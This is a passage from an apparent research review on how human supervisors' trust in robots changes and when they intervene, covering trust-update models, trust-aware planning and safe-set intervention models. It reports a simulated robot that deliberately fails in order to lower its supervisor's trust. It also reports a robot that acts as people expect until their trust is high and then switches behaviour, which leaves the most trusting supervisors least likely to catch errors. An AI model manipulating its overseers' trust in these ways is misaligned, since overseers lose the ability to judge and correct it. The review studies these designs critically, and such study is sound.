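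A simple calculation shows how the changes accumulate. Suppose, as an illustration, that every success adds 1.5 points and every error takes away 4.2. If r is the aid's reliability, then:

average change per trial = 1.5r − 4.2(1 − r)

The average change in trust per trial is zero when r = 4.2/5.7, so trust holds steady only if the aid is right about 74% of the time. At 80%, trust would rise by 0.36 points per trial, or about 14 points over 40 trials. At 70%, trust would fall by about 8 points over the same period, even though the aid is right more than twice as often as it is wrong.

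Trust can't keep rising and falling in fixed steps, because at 90% reliability someone who started at 60 would reach the maximum of 100 after 43 trials. The calculation also gives a gap of about 23 points between the 80% and 90% groups after 40 trials, but their actual slider ratings differed by only 8. The changes probably shrink as trust approaches the top of the scale, as people gain experience, or both.

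### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which the changes do become smaller. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Both start above zero, because people arrive with expectations. Each success adds a fixed weight, wₛ, to α, and each error adds another, w_f, to β. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

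trust = α / (α + β)

The two totals also define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible trust rating is. The formula above gives the distribution's average. As the totals grow, the curve narrows, so the model predicts a smaller range of likely ratings.

Suppose that a person starts with α = 6 and β = 4, that each success adds 1 to α, and that each error adds 2 to β. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

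| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 60.0% |
| Success | 7 | 4 | 63.6% |
| Success | 8 | 4 | 66.7% |
| Error | 8 | 6 | 57.1% |
| Success | 9 | 6 | 60.0% |
| Success | 10 | 6 | 62.5% |

The error lowers trust by 9.5 points, more than the previous two successes raised it. If the robot then completes 40 more trials, with 32 successes and 8 errors, the totals become 42 and 22, and trust is 65.6%. One more error would lower trust by only 2.0 points, because a single event matters less against a long record.

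If the robot's reliability r stays the same, trust eventually settles at:

r·wₛ / [r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f]

With the weights in the example and a reliability of 80%, trust settles at about 67%. If successes and errors had equal weight, it would settle at 80%, equal to the robot's reliability. Giving errors extra weight therefore keeps trust below reliability in this model, even after long experience. It is less clear whether this counts as undertrust, because a trust rating is not an estimate of reliability.

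Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while a detector with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90% warned them of threats. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers estimated typical weights from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using that person's first 10 ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The model's predictions were typically off by about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model and 14 for another model, Optimo. Guo and Yang removed inputs such as the person's interventions from the other two models so that all three used only the detector's record, so the comparison doesn't fully test those two.

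Asking people to rate their trust more often made the model's predictions more accurate. The error was about 6 points when the model received every second rating and 8.5 when it received only every twenty-fifth. A designer who wants to interrupt people less would have to accept some loss of accuracy.

The model also assumes that the robot's reliability stays constant and that the person learns right after each task whether the robot succeeded. The second assumption often fails when a supervisor takes over, because there is no clear success or error to count.

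### People update their trust in different ways

The model predicted some participants' ratings well and others' badly. Guo and Yang used a clustering algorithm to divide the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicted. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" had very low trust throughout.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people using a less reliable detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. They classified 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators, and the proportions did not differ significantly between reliability levels.

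Chung and Yang's average estimates differed widely between the types. Bayesian decision makers began with a predicted trust of about 64%, which would rise only to 66% after 100 trials in which the detector was right 66 times. Over the same trials, disbelievers' predicted trust would fall from about 18% to 15%. An error had 15 times the weight of a success for them, but most of their distrust was present before the detector made any mistakes. For oscillators, the model predicts an almost constant trust of about 52%, so it can't explain their swings.

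*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) also found these types. In its experiment, disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot. Oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. Chung and Yang predicted each person's type from personality and expectations correctly 70% of the time. Guessing that everybody was a Bayesian decision maker would have been right about as often, since 91 of the 130 people were, but would never have identified a disbeliever or an oscillator.

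Yang co-authored all three papers, so independent researchers still need to confirm the types. The algorithm also sorted people partly by how badly the model predicted their ratings, so "oscillator" may be a label for anyone the model does not fit.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) grouped people differently. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring, and participants chose its width. A wide ring travelled faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming that a survivor was there. Participants also did subtraction problems for extra points. They pressed a control to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each rise or fall counted as 5 points on a 100-point trust scale.

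The researchers described each person's trust with an equation of this form:

next trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + a constant

Performance counted as positive when the robots had recently found survivors faster than a benchmark based on their record so far, and negative when they had been slower. An ordinary linear model uses the same numbers throughout, so a good spell and an equally bad one change trust by the same amount in opposite directions. Williams and colleagues used a switched linear model, which has one set of numbers for good spells and another for bad ones, so trust can fall faster than it rises, or the reverse. Extra rules near 0 and 100 keep trust within that range.

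Williams and colleagues then grouped people by their values of A. They called 59.2% "ambivalent", because A was similar in good and bad spells. They called 32.6% "pessimistic", because they lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, and 8.2% "optimistic", because they did the opposite. These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, but don't match whole numbers of people out of 51. The grouping therefore seems to have left out two participants, and the optimistic group probably had only four members.

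The group names can also mislead, because they don't reflect B. In the ambivalent group's equation, a shortfall in performance changed trust 2.7 times as much as an equal surplus, so even this group reacted more strongly to bad news. In the pessimistic group's equation, B was negative in both good and bad spells, which would mean that better searching lowered their trust. That is hard to believe, so the model may not describe this group well.

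When the researchers predicted trust in a second session, each group's model had a smaller maximum error than a single model of everyone. Part of this advantage may come from the number of predictions, since the largest of 4 errors will usually be smaller than the largest of 49. Still, a robot that assumed every supervisor reacted like the average one would misjudge many of them.

### Do early failures cost more than late ones?

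In the running-tally model, an early error causes a bigger immediate drop in trust than a later one, but two people who have seen the same numbers of successes and errors end up with the same trust, whatever the order. Experiments on the timing of failures can test this.

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues had people operate a robot that became unreliable at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected trust, but participants' trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. In a follow-up, *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues asked participants about their trust at regular intervals during the run. Trust fell steeply when the robot became unreliable and recovered slowly once it worked well again.

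In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco summarises the results of the follow-up, which she co-authored. Early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones, and a questionnaire after the run could mask the effect. This suggests that early failures reduce trust more while people are working with the robot, but the evidence comes from just two experiments, with 12 and 16 participants. One of the measures was the area under the trust curve, which adds up trust over the whole run. If trust recovers slowly, an early drop lowers more of the curve than an equally deep late one.

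*A matter of consequences*, a later paper, also reports that a robot's errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning of the interaction and had severe consequences. Most of its evidence comes from 154 people who followed an interactive storyboard about a virtual robot. Only six people worked with a physical robot, over three weeks.

In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the robot's first failure. It did not change significantly between the second and third failures. Trust also did not depend significantly on whether the robot repeated one kind of failure or made three different kinds. But the first failure always came in the second of six puzzles, after only one puzzle without errors, so we can't tell whether the drop was large because the failure was early or because it was the first. A first failure after months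 of good work might reduce trust just as much.

Trust can even recover while errors continue. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that assist people physically. Ratings of a bathing robot's reliability and competence fell when it began to make errors, then returned almost to their starting level although the errors continued. This may be because people did not consider its mistakes very serious.

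The clearest contrary evidence comes from Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*. They analysed answers from 53 people who watched six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. Everyone saw two successes, two partial successes and two failures, but in different orders. At the end, people who had seen the failures last rated their trust in the robot at 2.59 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.68 for those who had seen them first and 3.65 for those who had seen them in the middle.

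The three groups did not differ significantly in the ratings they gave between videos. Similar averages were to be expected, because all the groups watched the same six performances and rated only how competent the robot had been in the video they had just seen. The experiment shows that late failures strongly affect people's final judgement, but it does not show how much trust people lost at each failure.

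The two sets of results are compatible if an early failure lowers trust for more of the session, while a late one is easier to remember when people fill in the questionnaire afterwards. Supervisors deciding whether to take over will probably act on their trust at that moment, so ratings taken during the task should predict their decisions better than ratings taken afterwards. If they decide the next day whether to use the robot again, a failure at the end of the session may matter more than an early one.

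## Do people who trust a robot intervene less, and does intervening change their trust?

A supervisor who is losing trust in a robot may still leave it alone if they doubt they could do better. Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators leave automation on while they trust it more than their own manual control, and take over when their self-confidence exceeds their trust. For example, an operator who rates their trust in a pump controller at 6 out of 10 would leave it on if they rated their confidence in manual control at 4, but would switch it off if they rated that confidence at 8.

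*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the second, a statistical model based on operators' trust, self-confidence and general leaning towards automatic or manual control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults. In the fourth, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

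Those percentages don't necessarily contradict the average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence, or the three slightly negative correlations that Patton's review includes from Lee and Moray's 1992 article, which are based on 18 operators. Those correlations compare different people, while Lee's model followed the same people from trial to trial. Someone who enjoys manual control may use the automation less than a colleague does, and still use it more whenever their own trust rises. Trust alone also doesn't account for the whole 61% to 87%, because Lee's model used other information too. Models of this type usually include what the person did on the previous trial, which makes people who rarely change a setting easy to predict.

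### Moving the bottles before the glass

If people intervene less when they trust a robot, the robot might reduce needless interventions by earning trust before it attempts anything risky. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), using a robot arm that cleared three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moved towards an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The points that the person and robot scored as a team are listed below, and the last column gives the threshold calculated from them.

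| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes | Intervening pays if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Never pays |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 33% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 25% |

The robot could not observe trust, so it treated trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 and kept a probability for each value. If the person let it take the glass, high values became more likely, and if the person stepped in, low values did. The researchers had estimated two things from 222 online participants: how trust changes after each event, and how trust affects the decision to intervene. For the decision, they used this rule:

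chance of leaving the robot alone = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which depends on trust, and S converts any number into a probability. If b rises from 60% to 90%, the chance that the person lets the robot move the glass rises from 14% to 86%, but for a bottle it rises only from 65% to 71%. A distrustful person will therefore usually let the robot move a bottle, so the robot can build trust by moving bottles.

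The robot planned its moves with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions when something important is hidden. It took the bottles first and the glass last. A comparison robot ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass, then took the can and then the bottles.

In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos of one robot or the other and chose whether to intervene. Those with the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real arm, and the reductions were 100% for the can and 71% for the glass. The trust-aware teams also scored significantly more points in both experiments. Each laboratory group had ten people, with one glass each, so the 71% reduction must mean that seven people intervened in one group and two in the trust-aware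 group. With numbers this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Neither robot failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a false positive. The participants couldn't know that, and some had good reason to protect the glass from an arm they had never seen work.

People assigned to the trust-aware robot intervened less, but their average trust over the session was not significantly higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who saw the comparison robot handle the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once. The average also doesn't show how much people trusted the robot when it reached for the glass. Because the researchers assigned the order of the objects, the experiment shows that the order changed how often people intervened. It is weaker evidence that trust was the reason, since people may also have settled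 into a habit of leaving the robot alone by the time it reached the fifth object. In the data from the 222 participants, a rule that included trust predicted interventions only slightly better than one that left it out, despite having more adjustable parameters.

A robot that plans around trust will not always try to increase it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so the team did better if the person stepped in. When the robot was also allowed to fail on purpose, it reached for the can first to see how the person reacted. If the person left it alone, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would trust it less and take the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. The researchers did not try deliberate failure on real people, who might react badly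 if they found out the robot was failing on purpose.

### A robot that can ask for help

A robot can also avoid an unwanted takeover by asking for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), students supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot sometimes asked the student to collect an object by remote control instead of trying itself. When it did try, it succeeded in 97% of attempts at easy objects and 75% of attempts at hard ones, where an obstacle blocked the direct path. Students could interrupt an attempt before the robot reached the object. The researchers analysed data from 33 of the 39 people they recruited, excluding those who were inattentive or did not follow the instructions.

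The researchers assumed that each student's trust was either high or low at any moment, and estimated which from the student's behaviour. With hard objects, the probability that students did not intervene was 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. With easy objects, they almost never intervened.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.43 comes partly from the method. The researchers fitted a model with two hidden states to explain when students interrupted, and called the state with more interruptions "low trust". They then checked this label against the trust ratings students gave after each shelf. The estimated probability of high trust tended to rise with the ratings, so the label is reasonable. But the comparison used the median for each rating, which doesn't show how much individual students differed.

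The researchers also estimated how trust changed after each event. These are the results for hard objects, with the uncertainty of each estimate in brackets:

| Event | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds alone | 0.64 (±0.27) | 0 (±0.04) |
| Robot fails, or student interrupts | 0.12 (±0.30) | 0.33 (±0.07) |
| Robot asks for help | 0.13 (±0.17) | 0 (±0.06) |

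Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that asking for help can repair trust, but their estimate of 0.13 is smaller than its uncertainty and almost the same as the estimate for a failure or interruption. There is better evidence that a help request doesn't reduce trust that is already high. The model can't show how interrupting affects trust, because the researchers grouped every interruption with the robot's failures as a bad experience.

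They then used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help. With hard objects, it asked whenever it was less than about 73% sure that trust was high. The scoring alone explains this threshold, although the researchers describe asking as a way to build trust. An attempt at a hard object earned 1.25 points on average if the student left the robot alone and nothing if the student interrupted, while asking for help earned 1 point. Asking was therefore better whenever the chance of being left alone was below 80%. Since that chance was 94% with high trust and 43% with low trust, asking was better when the probability of high trust was below about 73%.

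In a second experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, this robot had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help. People also trusted it more afterwards. But the benefit may have come just from asking for help with hard objects, regardless of the student's trust, so a robot that asked equally often but at random would have been a fairer comparison.

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, separated interruptions from failures and asked people to rate their trust after every trial. Only 11 people took part in the main experiment. They supervised the same kind of robot while using a mouse to follow a moving ball on another screen. The researchers fitted this equation to the ratings, which ran along an 11-point scale:

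next trust = 0.92 × current trust + effect of the latest event

The effect was about +0.77 for a success, −0.4 for a failure and −0.12 for an interruption. For a help request, it was +0.52 with hard objects and +0.26 with easy ones. The equation also subtracts 8% of current trust on every trial, so the total change is lower than these numbers. The table shows the total predicted change for someone whose trust is 7.

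| Event | Average rating after the event | Predicted change from 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 7.37 | +0.2 |
| Robot asks for help | 7.03 | −0.04 (hard), −0.30 (easy) |
| Robot fails | 6.60 | About −1.0 |
| Person interrupts | 6.17 | −0.68 |

When the robot asks for help, predicted trust rises only if it was below 6.5 for a hard object or 3.25 for an easy one. So asking for help may reassure someone who doubts the robot but does little for someone who already trusts it. The robot asked for help in 30% of hard trials and 10% of easy ones, and much more frequent requests could have a different effect.

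Mangalindan and Srivastava recorded lower average trust ratings after interruptions than after failures, yet the equation predicts that an interruption reduces trust less than a failure does when both start from the same level of trust. People probably already trusted the robot less when they decided to interrupt, which would explain much of the low trust recorded afterward.

People also stepped in more when they were less absorbed in their other task, whether or not they trusted the robot less. With hard objects, the fitted model predicts that someone with a trust of 7 who is absorbed in the ball task (8 out of 10) will leave the robot alone 87% of the time. That drops to 79% if trust is three points lower, and to 67% if absorption is three points lower. The effect of trust here is much smaller than the gap between 0.94 and 0.43. That may be because this study estimated trust from people's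 own ratings, though the second task and the tiny sample could also explain it.

### Interventions as evidence of trust

If distrustful people step in more, a robot can use their interventions to estimate how much they trust it. Xu and Gregory Dudek developed a model that does this, called OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which Xu (2016) describes in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*. The model divides a session into short periods and estimates the supervisor's trust during each one. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) lists the four kinds of information OPTIMo uses: whether the robot did its task well, whether the supervisor intervened, any report that trust had risen or fallen, and any direct rating of trust. Xu trained a separate version for each person, because people differ in how readily they step in.

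The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose trust is equally likely to be high or low, and a supervisor intervenes in 10% of periods when trust is high and 40% when it is low. (These numbers are only for illustration, and OPTIMo uses a finer scale of trust.) After an intervention, the probability of low trust rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4), or 80%. After a period without one, it falls only to 40%, so a single intervention changes the estimate much more than a single period without one.

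An intervention is weaker evidence of low trust when it could have other causes. Suppose that the same supervisor also takes over in 30% of periods for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a change of destination. The total intervention rates become 37% when trust is high and 58% when it is low, and an intervention now raises the probability of low trust only to 61%. A robot that ignored the other reasons would infer distrust too quickly.

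Xu saw this problem in a trial of a self-steering vehicle that learned from its passengers' corrections. Four roboticists rode along a one-kilometre gravel track and steered for about 40% of the time. Some took over before hazards such as a water-filled ditch, even though the vehicle had been following the track consistently. Some of their steering was also meant to teach the vehicle. Once it had learned the route, the riders raised its speed from as little as 2 km/h to as much as 20 km/h, which suggests growing confidence. A count of takeovers alone would not have shown why the riders steered or that they raised the speed.

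### How low trust can sustain itself

Supervisors who take over usually do not see what the robot would have done, so those who trust it too little may never get the evidence that would correct their opinion.

Suppose two people supervise an arm that never drops a glass, and each steps in if they think the chance of failure is above 25%, as in the table-clearing game. Ana starts as if she had already seen 8 successes and 2 failures, so she expects the arm to succeed 80% of the time. She leaves it alone, and after 20 successes her estimate is 28/30, or 93%. Ben starts as if he had seen 7 successes and 3 failures, which gives 70%. He takes over all 20 times and learns nothing about the arm, so his estimate is still 70%. The gap between their estimates has grown from 10 to 23 percentage points, and it would persist however long they worked.

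Ben lets the arm move three bottles because a failure would do no damage. If he counts those successes as evidence about the glass, his estimate rises to 10/13, or 77%, and he lets the arm move the glass too. But if skill with bottles doesn't predict skill with glasses, the same sequence could lead someone to trust the robot too much.

The opposite mistake, trusting a poor robot, is easier to correct because the supervisor leaves the robot alone and sees it fail, as long as they are watching. But people may also watch a robot less when they trust it. Zahedi and colleagues assumed this in a model that lets a robot plan around its supervisor's trust. They compared how four versions of a robot affected trust and the team's costs. In each of ten rounds, participants chose between monitoring a robot on a grid map and labelling pictures for extra points. The robot's map differed from theirs, so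 its shortest route could look like a mistake. Participants received 50 points if they stopped the robot and 100 if it reached its goal.

One version of the robot followed the routes people expected until their trust was high, then switched to the shortest routes. Average trust in the last round was 0.74 out of 1 with this robot and 0.39 with one that always took the shortest route. The researchers recruited 79 people, nearly all students. They excluded anyone who had monitored three or fewer rounds, which may have removed some of the most trusting participants.

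In the researchers' model, a supervisor who doesn't watch the robot can come to trust it more after learning that it reached its goal, without seeing the odd route it took. This added trust is helpful if the robot's map is correct, as the model assumes. If the map were sometimes wrong, the supervisors who trusted the robot most would be the least likely to catch its errors. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that such a robot should avoid encouraging complete trust.

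### Does intervening lower trust?

Trust ratings are lower after interventions, but whatever prompted the intervention may have lowered them. For example, a robot arm might wobble as it approaches a glass. The wobble lowers the supervisor's trust from 8 to 6, and they take over. On runs without a wobble, trust stays at 8 and they leave the arm alone. Average trust would then be 2 points lower after takeovers, even though taking over had no effect on trust. Adjusting for trust at the end of the previous run, as Mangalindan and Srivastava did, doesn't solve this, because the wobble comes after that rating and before the takeover.

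Intervening could still plausibly affect trust in itself. Patton describes Sheridan's 1989 proposal that depending on a machine raises trust in it, because people want to trust what they depend on. By the same reasoning, someone who has just overridden a robot may come to distrust it to justify doing so. A takeover also removes a chance for the robot to succeed, so trust may fail to rise without falling. In Chen and colleagues' data, trust rose after a success but stayed about the same or dipped slightly after an intervention. This fits the explanation that trust missed a chance to rise better than it fits a strong effect of intervening, though the same selection problem applies.

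An experiment could separate these explanations by letting chance decide who takes over. Participants would supervise a simulated arm packing fragile parts, and rate their trust before and after each run. The arm would always approach the part in the same way. Just before it gripped the part, the computer would choose one of three instructions at random:

- leave the arm alone and watch the result
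- leave the arm alone while the screen goes blank, so that the result stays hidden
- take over and pack the part by hand

People learn as little about the arm's ability when they take over as when a blank screen hides the result. If their trust is lower after takeovers than after blank screens, something about taking over has lowered it. Comparing runs with visible and hidden results shows how much trust people gain or lose from seeing what happens. If changes in trust have a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100 from run to run, and the true effect varies between people by about 2 points, then about 50 people doing 20 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1 point.

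Taking over when told to is different from choosing to, so a second part of the experiment would let participants decide. They would lose 1 point for a takeover on some runs and 6 on others, assigned at random. Suppose that people take over on 40% of the low-penalty runs and 15% of the high-penalty runs, and that trust is 0.5 points lower after the low-penalty runs. The estimate would then be that a takeover lowers trust by 2 points (−0.5/0.25) among people whose decision depends on the penalty. This estimate is valid only if the penalty affects trust solely by changing whether people take over. It could be wrong if, for example, people watched the arm more closely when the penalty was high, which an eye tracker could detect.

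Another group could watch recordings of the same runs without any control over the arm. These viewers would have no action of their own to justify, but they might take the supervisor's decision to intervene as a sign that the arm was about to fail. If their trust fell as much as the supervisors' did, self-justification would be an unlikely explanation for the drop.

After each takeover, the simulator could also show half of the supervisors what the arm would have done if they hadn't intervened. Those who saw that it would have succeeded might regain trust and step in less on the next run. If they did, a robot could help a supervisor like Ben by displaying its planned movement, without first finding bottles to move.

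## Why do supervisors step in when the robot is doing fine?

A supervisor can have a fair opinion of a robot and still misjudge what it is about to do. In McPherson and colleagues' obstacle game, players often removed an obstacle that every nearby robot had detected and would have driven around. The researchers suggest that people predict a robot's path by roughly simulating it in their heads. If they imagine the robot turning more slowly than it really does, they will think it is in trouble while it still has room to turn.

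### The region a supervisor thinks is safe

A robot's safe set contains every position and direction of travel from which it can still avoid all the obstacles if it steers well. A robot driving alongside a wall may be safe half a metre away, while one heading straight for the wall may already be too close at two metres. If a slippery floor could make the robot slide off course, the safe set includes only the positions and directions from which it could still avoid the obstacles despite the worst possible slide.

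The supervisor also has a safe set in mind, but it depends on how well they think the robot can turn. At the game's speed and turning rate, the tightest circle a robot could drive had a radius of 3 units. Suppose a round obstacle has a radius of 1 unit. A robot heading straight for its centre must start to turn at least 2.65 units from the centre, because √((3 + 1)² − 3²) = 2.65. A supervisor who thinks the robot turns only three-quarters as fast believes its tightest circle has a radius of 4 units, so they expect it to start turning at least 3 units away. When the robot is between those two distances, it can still turn in time, but the supervisor believes that it can't. If the supervisor then removes the obstacle and the robot had detected it, the removal is a false positive.

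McPherson and colleagues describe this with a margin, which is the closest the robot would come to the obstacle if it steered as well as possible from that moment on. Supervisors judge the margin using their own idea of how the robot turns, and step in when:

perceived margin ≤ μ + w

Here μ is the smallest gap the supervisor will usually accept, and w is a random amount that changes with each judgement, representing errors of perception and differences in reaction time. w is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A cautious supervisor has a high μ, and an inconsistent one has a high σ.

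### Estimating the threshold from past interventions

To estimate these numbers, the researchers let each participant drive a robot with the keyboard for a minute to get used to how it moved. Participants then watched a robot drive towards obstacles and stepped in when they thought they had to, about 40 times each.

The calculation is simple once we know how well the supervisor thinks the robot can turn. Suppose the perceived margins at five interventions were 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 units. The best estimate of μ is their average, 0.6, and the best estimate of σ is their standard deviation, about 0.17.

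The researchers did not know how well each participant thought the robot could turn, so they repeated the calculation for a range of turning rates and chose the one that made the observed interventions most probable. When the margins are modeled with a normal curve, this is the rate for which they vary least. In one example set of interventions, the best-fitting rate was three-quarters of the robot's real turning rate. Someone who underestimates the robot's turning and someone who wants a wide gap will both step in early, so the method needs interventions from many angles to tell them apart.

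The robot can then start to avoid obstacles at the supervisor's threshold instead of its own. If it always turns before the supervisor would worry, then whenever it carries on past that point, it can't have detected the obstacle, and the supervisor is right to step in. But a real supervisor's threshold varies. With the numbers above, a robot that turned at a margin of 0.6 would still prompt an intervention about half the time. To avoid more than 97% of the interventions, it would have to turn at μ + 2σ, or about 0.93, and take a longer route.

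*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback* (2025) presents a later method that doesn't need a normal curve. People only have to stop the robot when it becomes unsafe, and the result is a warning system that will flag a chosen share of future errors, such as 90%. That guarantee limits misses but not false alarms, and if people stop the robot too readily, the system will also learn to be too cautious.

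### Three ways of driving round an obstacle

In the main task, each participant supervised three teams of robots that began avoiding detected obstacles at different points. The standard team turned at the last safe moment. The learned team turned at the threshold the researchers had estimated for that participant. The conservative team behaved as if every obstacle were twice its real size.

| Driving style | False positives per trial | Predicted share of standard | Observed share of standard |
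|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 29.0% | 37.3% |

Participants made significantly fewer false positives with the learned team (p = 0.03) and the conservative team (p < 0.01) than with the standard team. The difference between the learned and conservative teams was not significant.

The researchers based their predictions on the 440 interventions that participants had made before the game. In 397 of them, the participant stepped in before the standard team would have turned, so doing the same in the game would have produced a false positive. Only 115 came before the conservative team would have turned, 29% as many. The researchers expected half of the 440 to come before the learned team would have turned, because that team turned at each participant's average threshold.

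The prediction was close for the learned team, but with the conservative team, participants made about one more false positive per trial than expected (4.7 instead of 3.6). Some false positives may have little to do with how near the robot comes to an obstacle. A player watching several robots may lose track of one and remove an obstacle to be safe.

In the other 43 interventions, about 10% of the total, the participant stepped in after the robot's last chance to turn away. The idealised supervisor in the theory never waits that long. The researchers also excluded anyone whose estimated safe set was less cautious than the real one. The analysis of false positives appears to have included 11 of the 12 participants, judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about supervisors who expect too much of a robot. They tend to step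 in too late, so having the robot turn earlier would probably prevent few needless interventions.

Removing an obstacle cost half as much as a crash, so by the c/L rule it was worthwhile only when a crash was more likely than not. Of 100 robots approaching an obstacle, about 80 will have detected it. Once 60 of those 80 have begun to turn, 40 robots are still driving straight, and half of them, the 20 that missed the obstacle, will crash. Removing the obstacle was not worthwhile before that point, and it was probably better to wait slightly longer, because a new obstacle appeared elsewhere after every removal.

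A player who knew exactly when the standard robots turned could wait until then and never step in unnecessarily, but would have little time left to save a robot that kept going. If the robots turn earlier, the player finds out sooner which ones have not seen the obstacle.

The model treats μ as fixed, so the researchers would have to estimate it again if the penalties changed.

### Fewer false positives, but perhaps no more trust

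McPherson and colleagues interpreted the fall in false positives as a gain in trust, but their model can explain the fall without one. They estimated the thresholds before participants had met any of the three teams. The model's predictions, which assumed that those thresholds stayed the same during the game, were roughly right. People may have stepped in less without trusting the robots more, simply because the robots no longer came close enough to worry them.

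Participants did not rate their trust significantly higher with the learned team than with the standard one (F(1,9) = 1.86, p = 0.21), but with only ten people in the test, the result is compatible with either no change in trust or a moderate one. It corresponds to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. A study with ten people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 would take about 45 people.

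Participants also had no clear preference between the learned and conservative teams (p = 0.8), even though the learned team took shorter detours for 9 of the 11. The researchers suggest that people cared more about understanding the robots than about short routes. Three participants also had little basis for a preference because the two teams drove very similarly for them. In this game, keeping well away from every obstacle worked about as well as fitting a model to each person. A personal threshold might be more useful in a crowded warehouse, where wide detours would slow the robots down or block the aisles.

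### Stepping in without expecting a crash

The safe-set model assumes that supervisors step in only to prevent a collision. The broader model in *MILE* predicts that people will intervene when their own next move seems considerably better than the one they expect from the robot, so a slow or roundabout route can also prompt them to step in.

*Q-OIL* (2026) found this pattern among eight people who supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, but their moves were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, based on how well each move would have set up the rest of the task. Because the comparison is between single moves, a correction that included some poor ones may still have rescued the task.

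People also step in because they are uncomfortable. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a 1.18-metre-tall humanoid robot walk towards 41 seated people. Participants pressed a button to stop it at the nearest distance they still found comfortable. They stopped it about 62 to 66 centimetres away on average when its arms were down, and about 98 centimetres away when its arms were stretched out in front.

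The outstretched arms reached 45 centimetres beyond the robot's chest, but people stopped the robot only 31 to 36 centimetres farther away, so they let its hands come closer than they had let its chest. The longer reach could explain the whole increase in distance, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from a reaction to the posture.

Some drivers also take over simply because they want the car to drive differently. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) notes that at low levels of automation, drivers take control much more often on their own initiative than at the car's request. A driver who presses the accelerator because the car slows too early for a speed limit may trust it completely to avoid a crash, so more trust would not reduce these interventions.

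### Novices step in earlier

Experience changes what people expect of a robot, so it could also change when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in AI or robotics but were new to the simulator, and 5 were experienced operators. Everyone watched the same recording of the robot, which ran into difficulty at a planned point, such as a dead end or narrow passage. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then ended, and the researchers later simulated what would have happened next.

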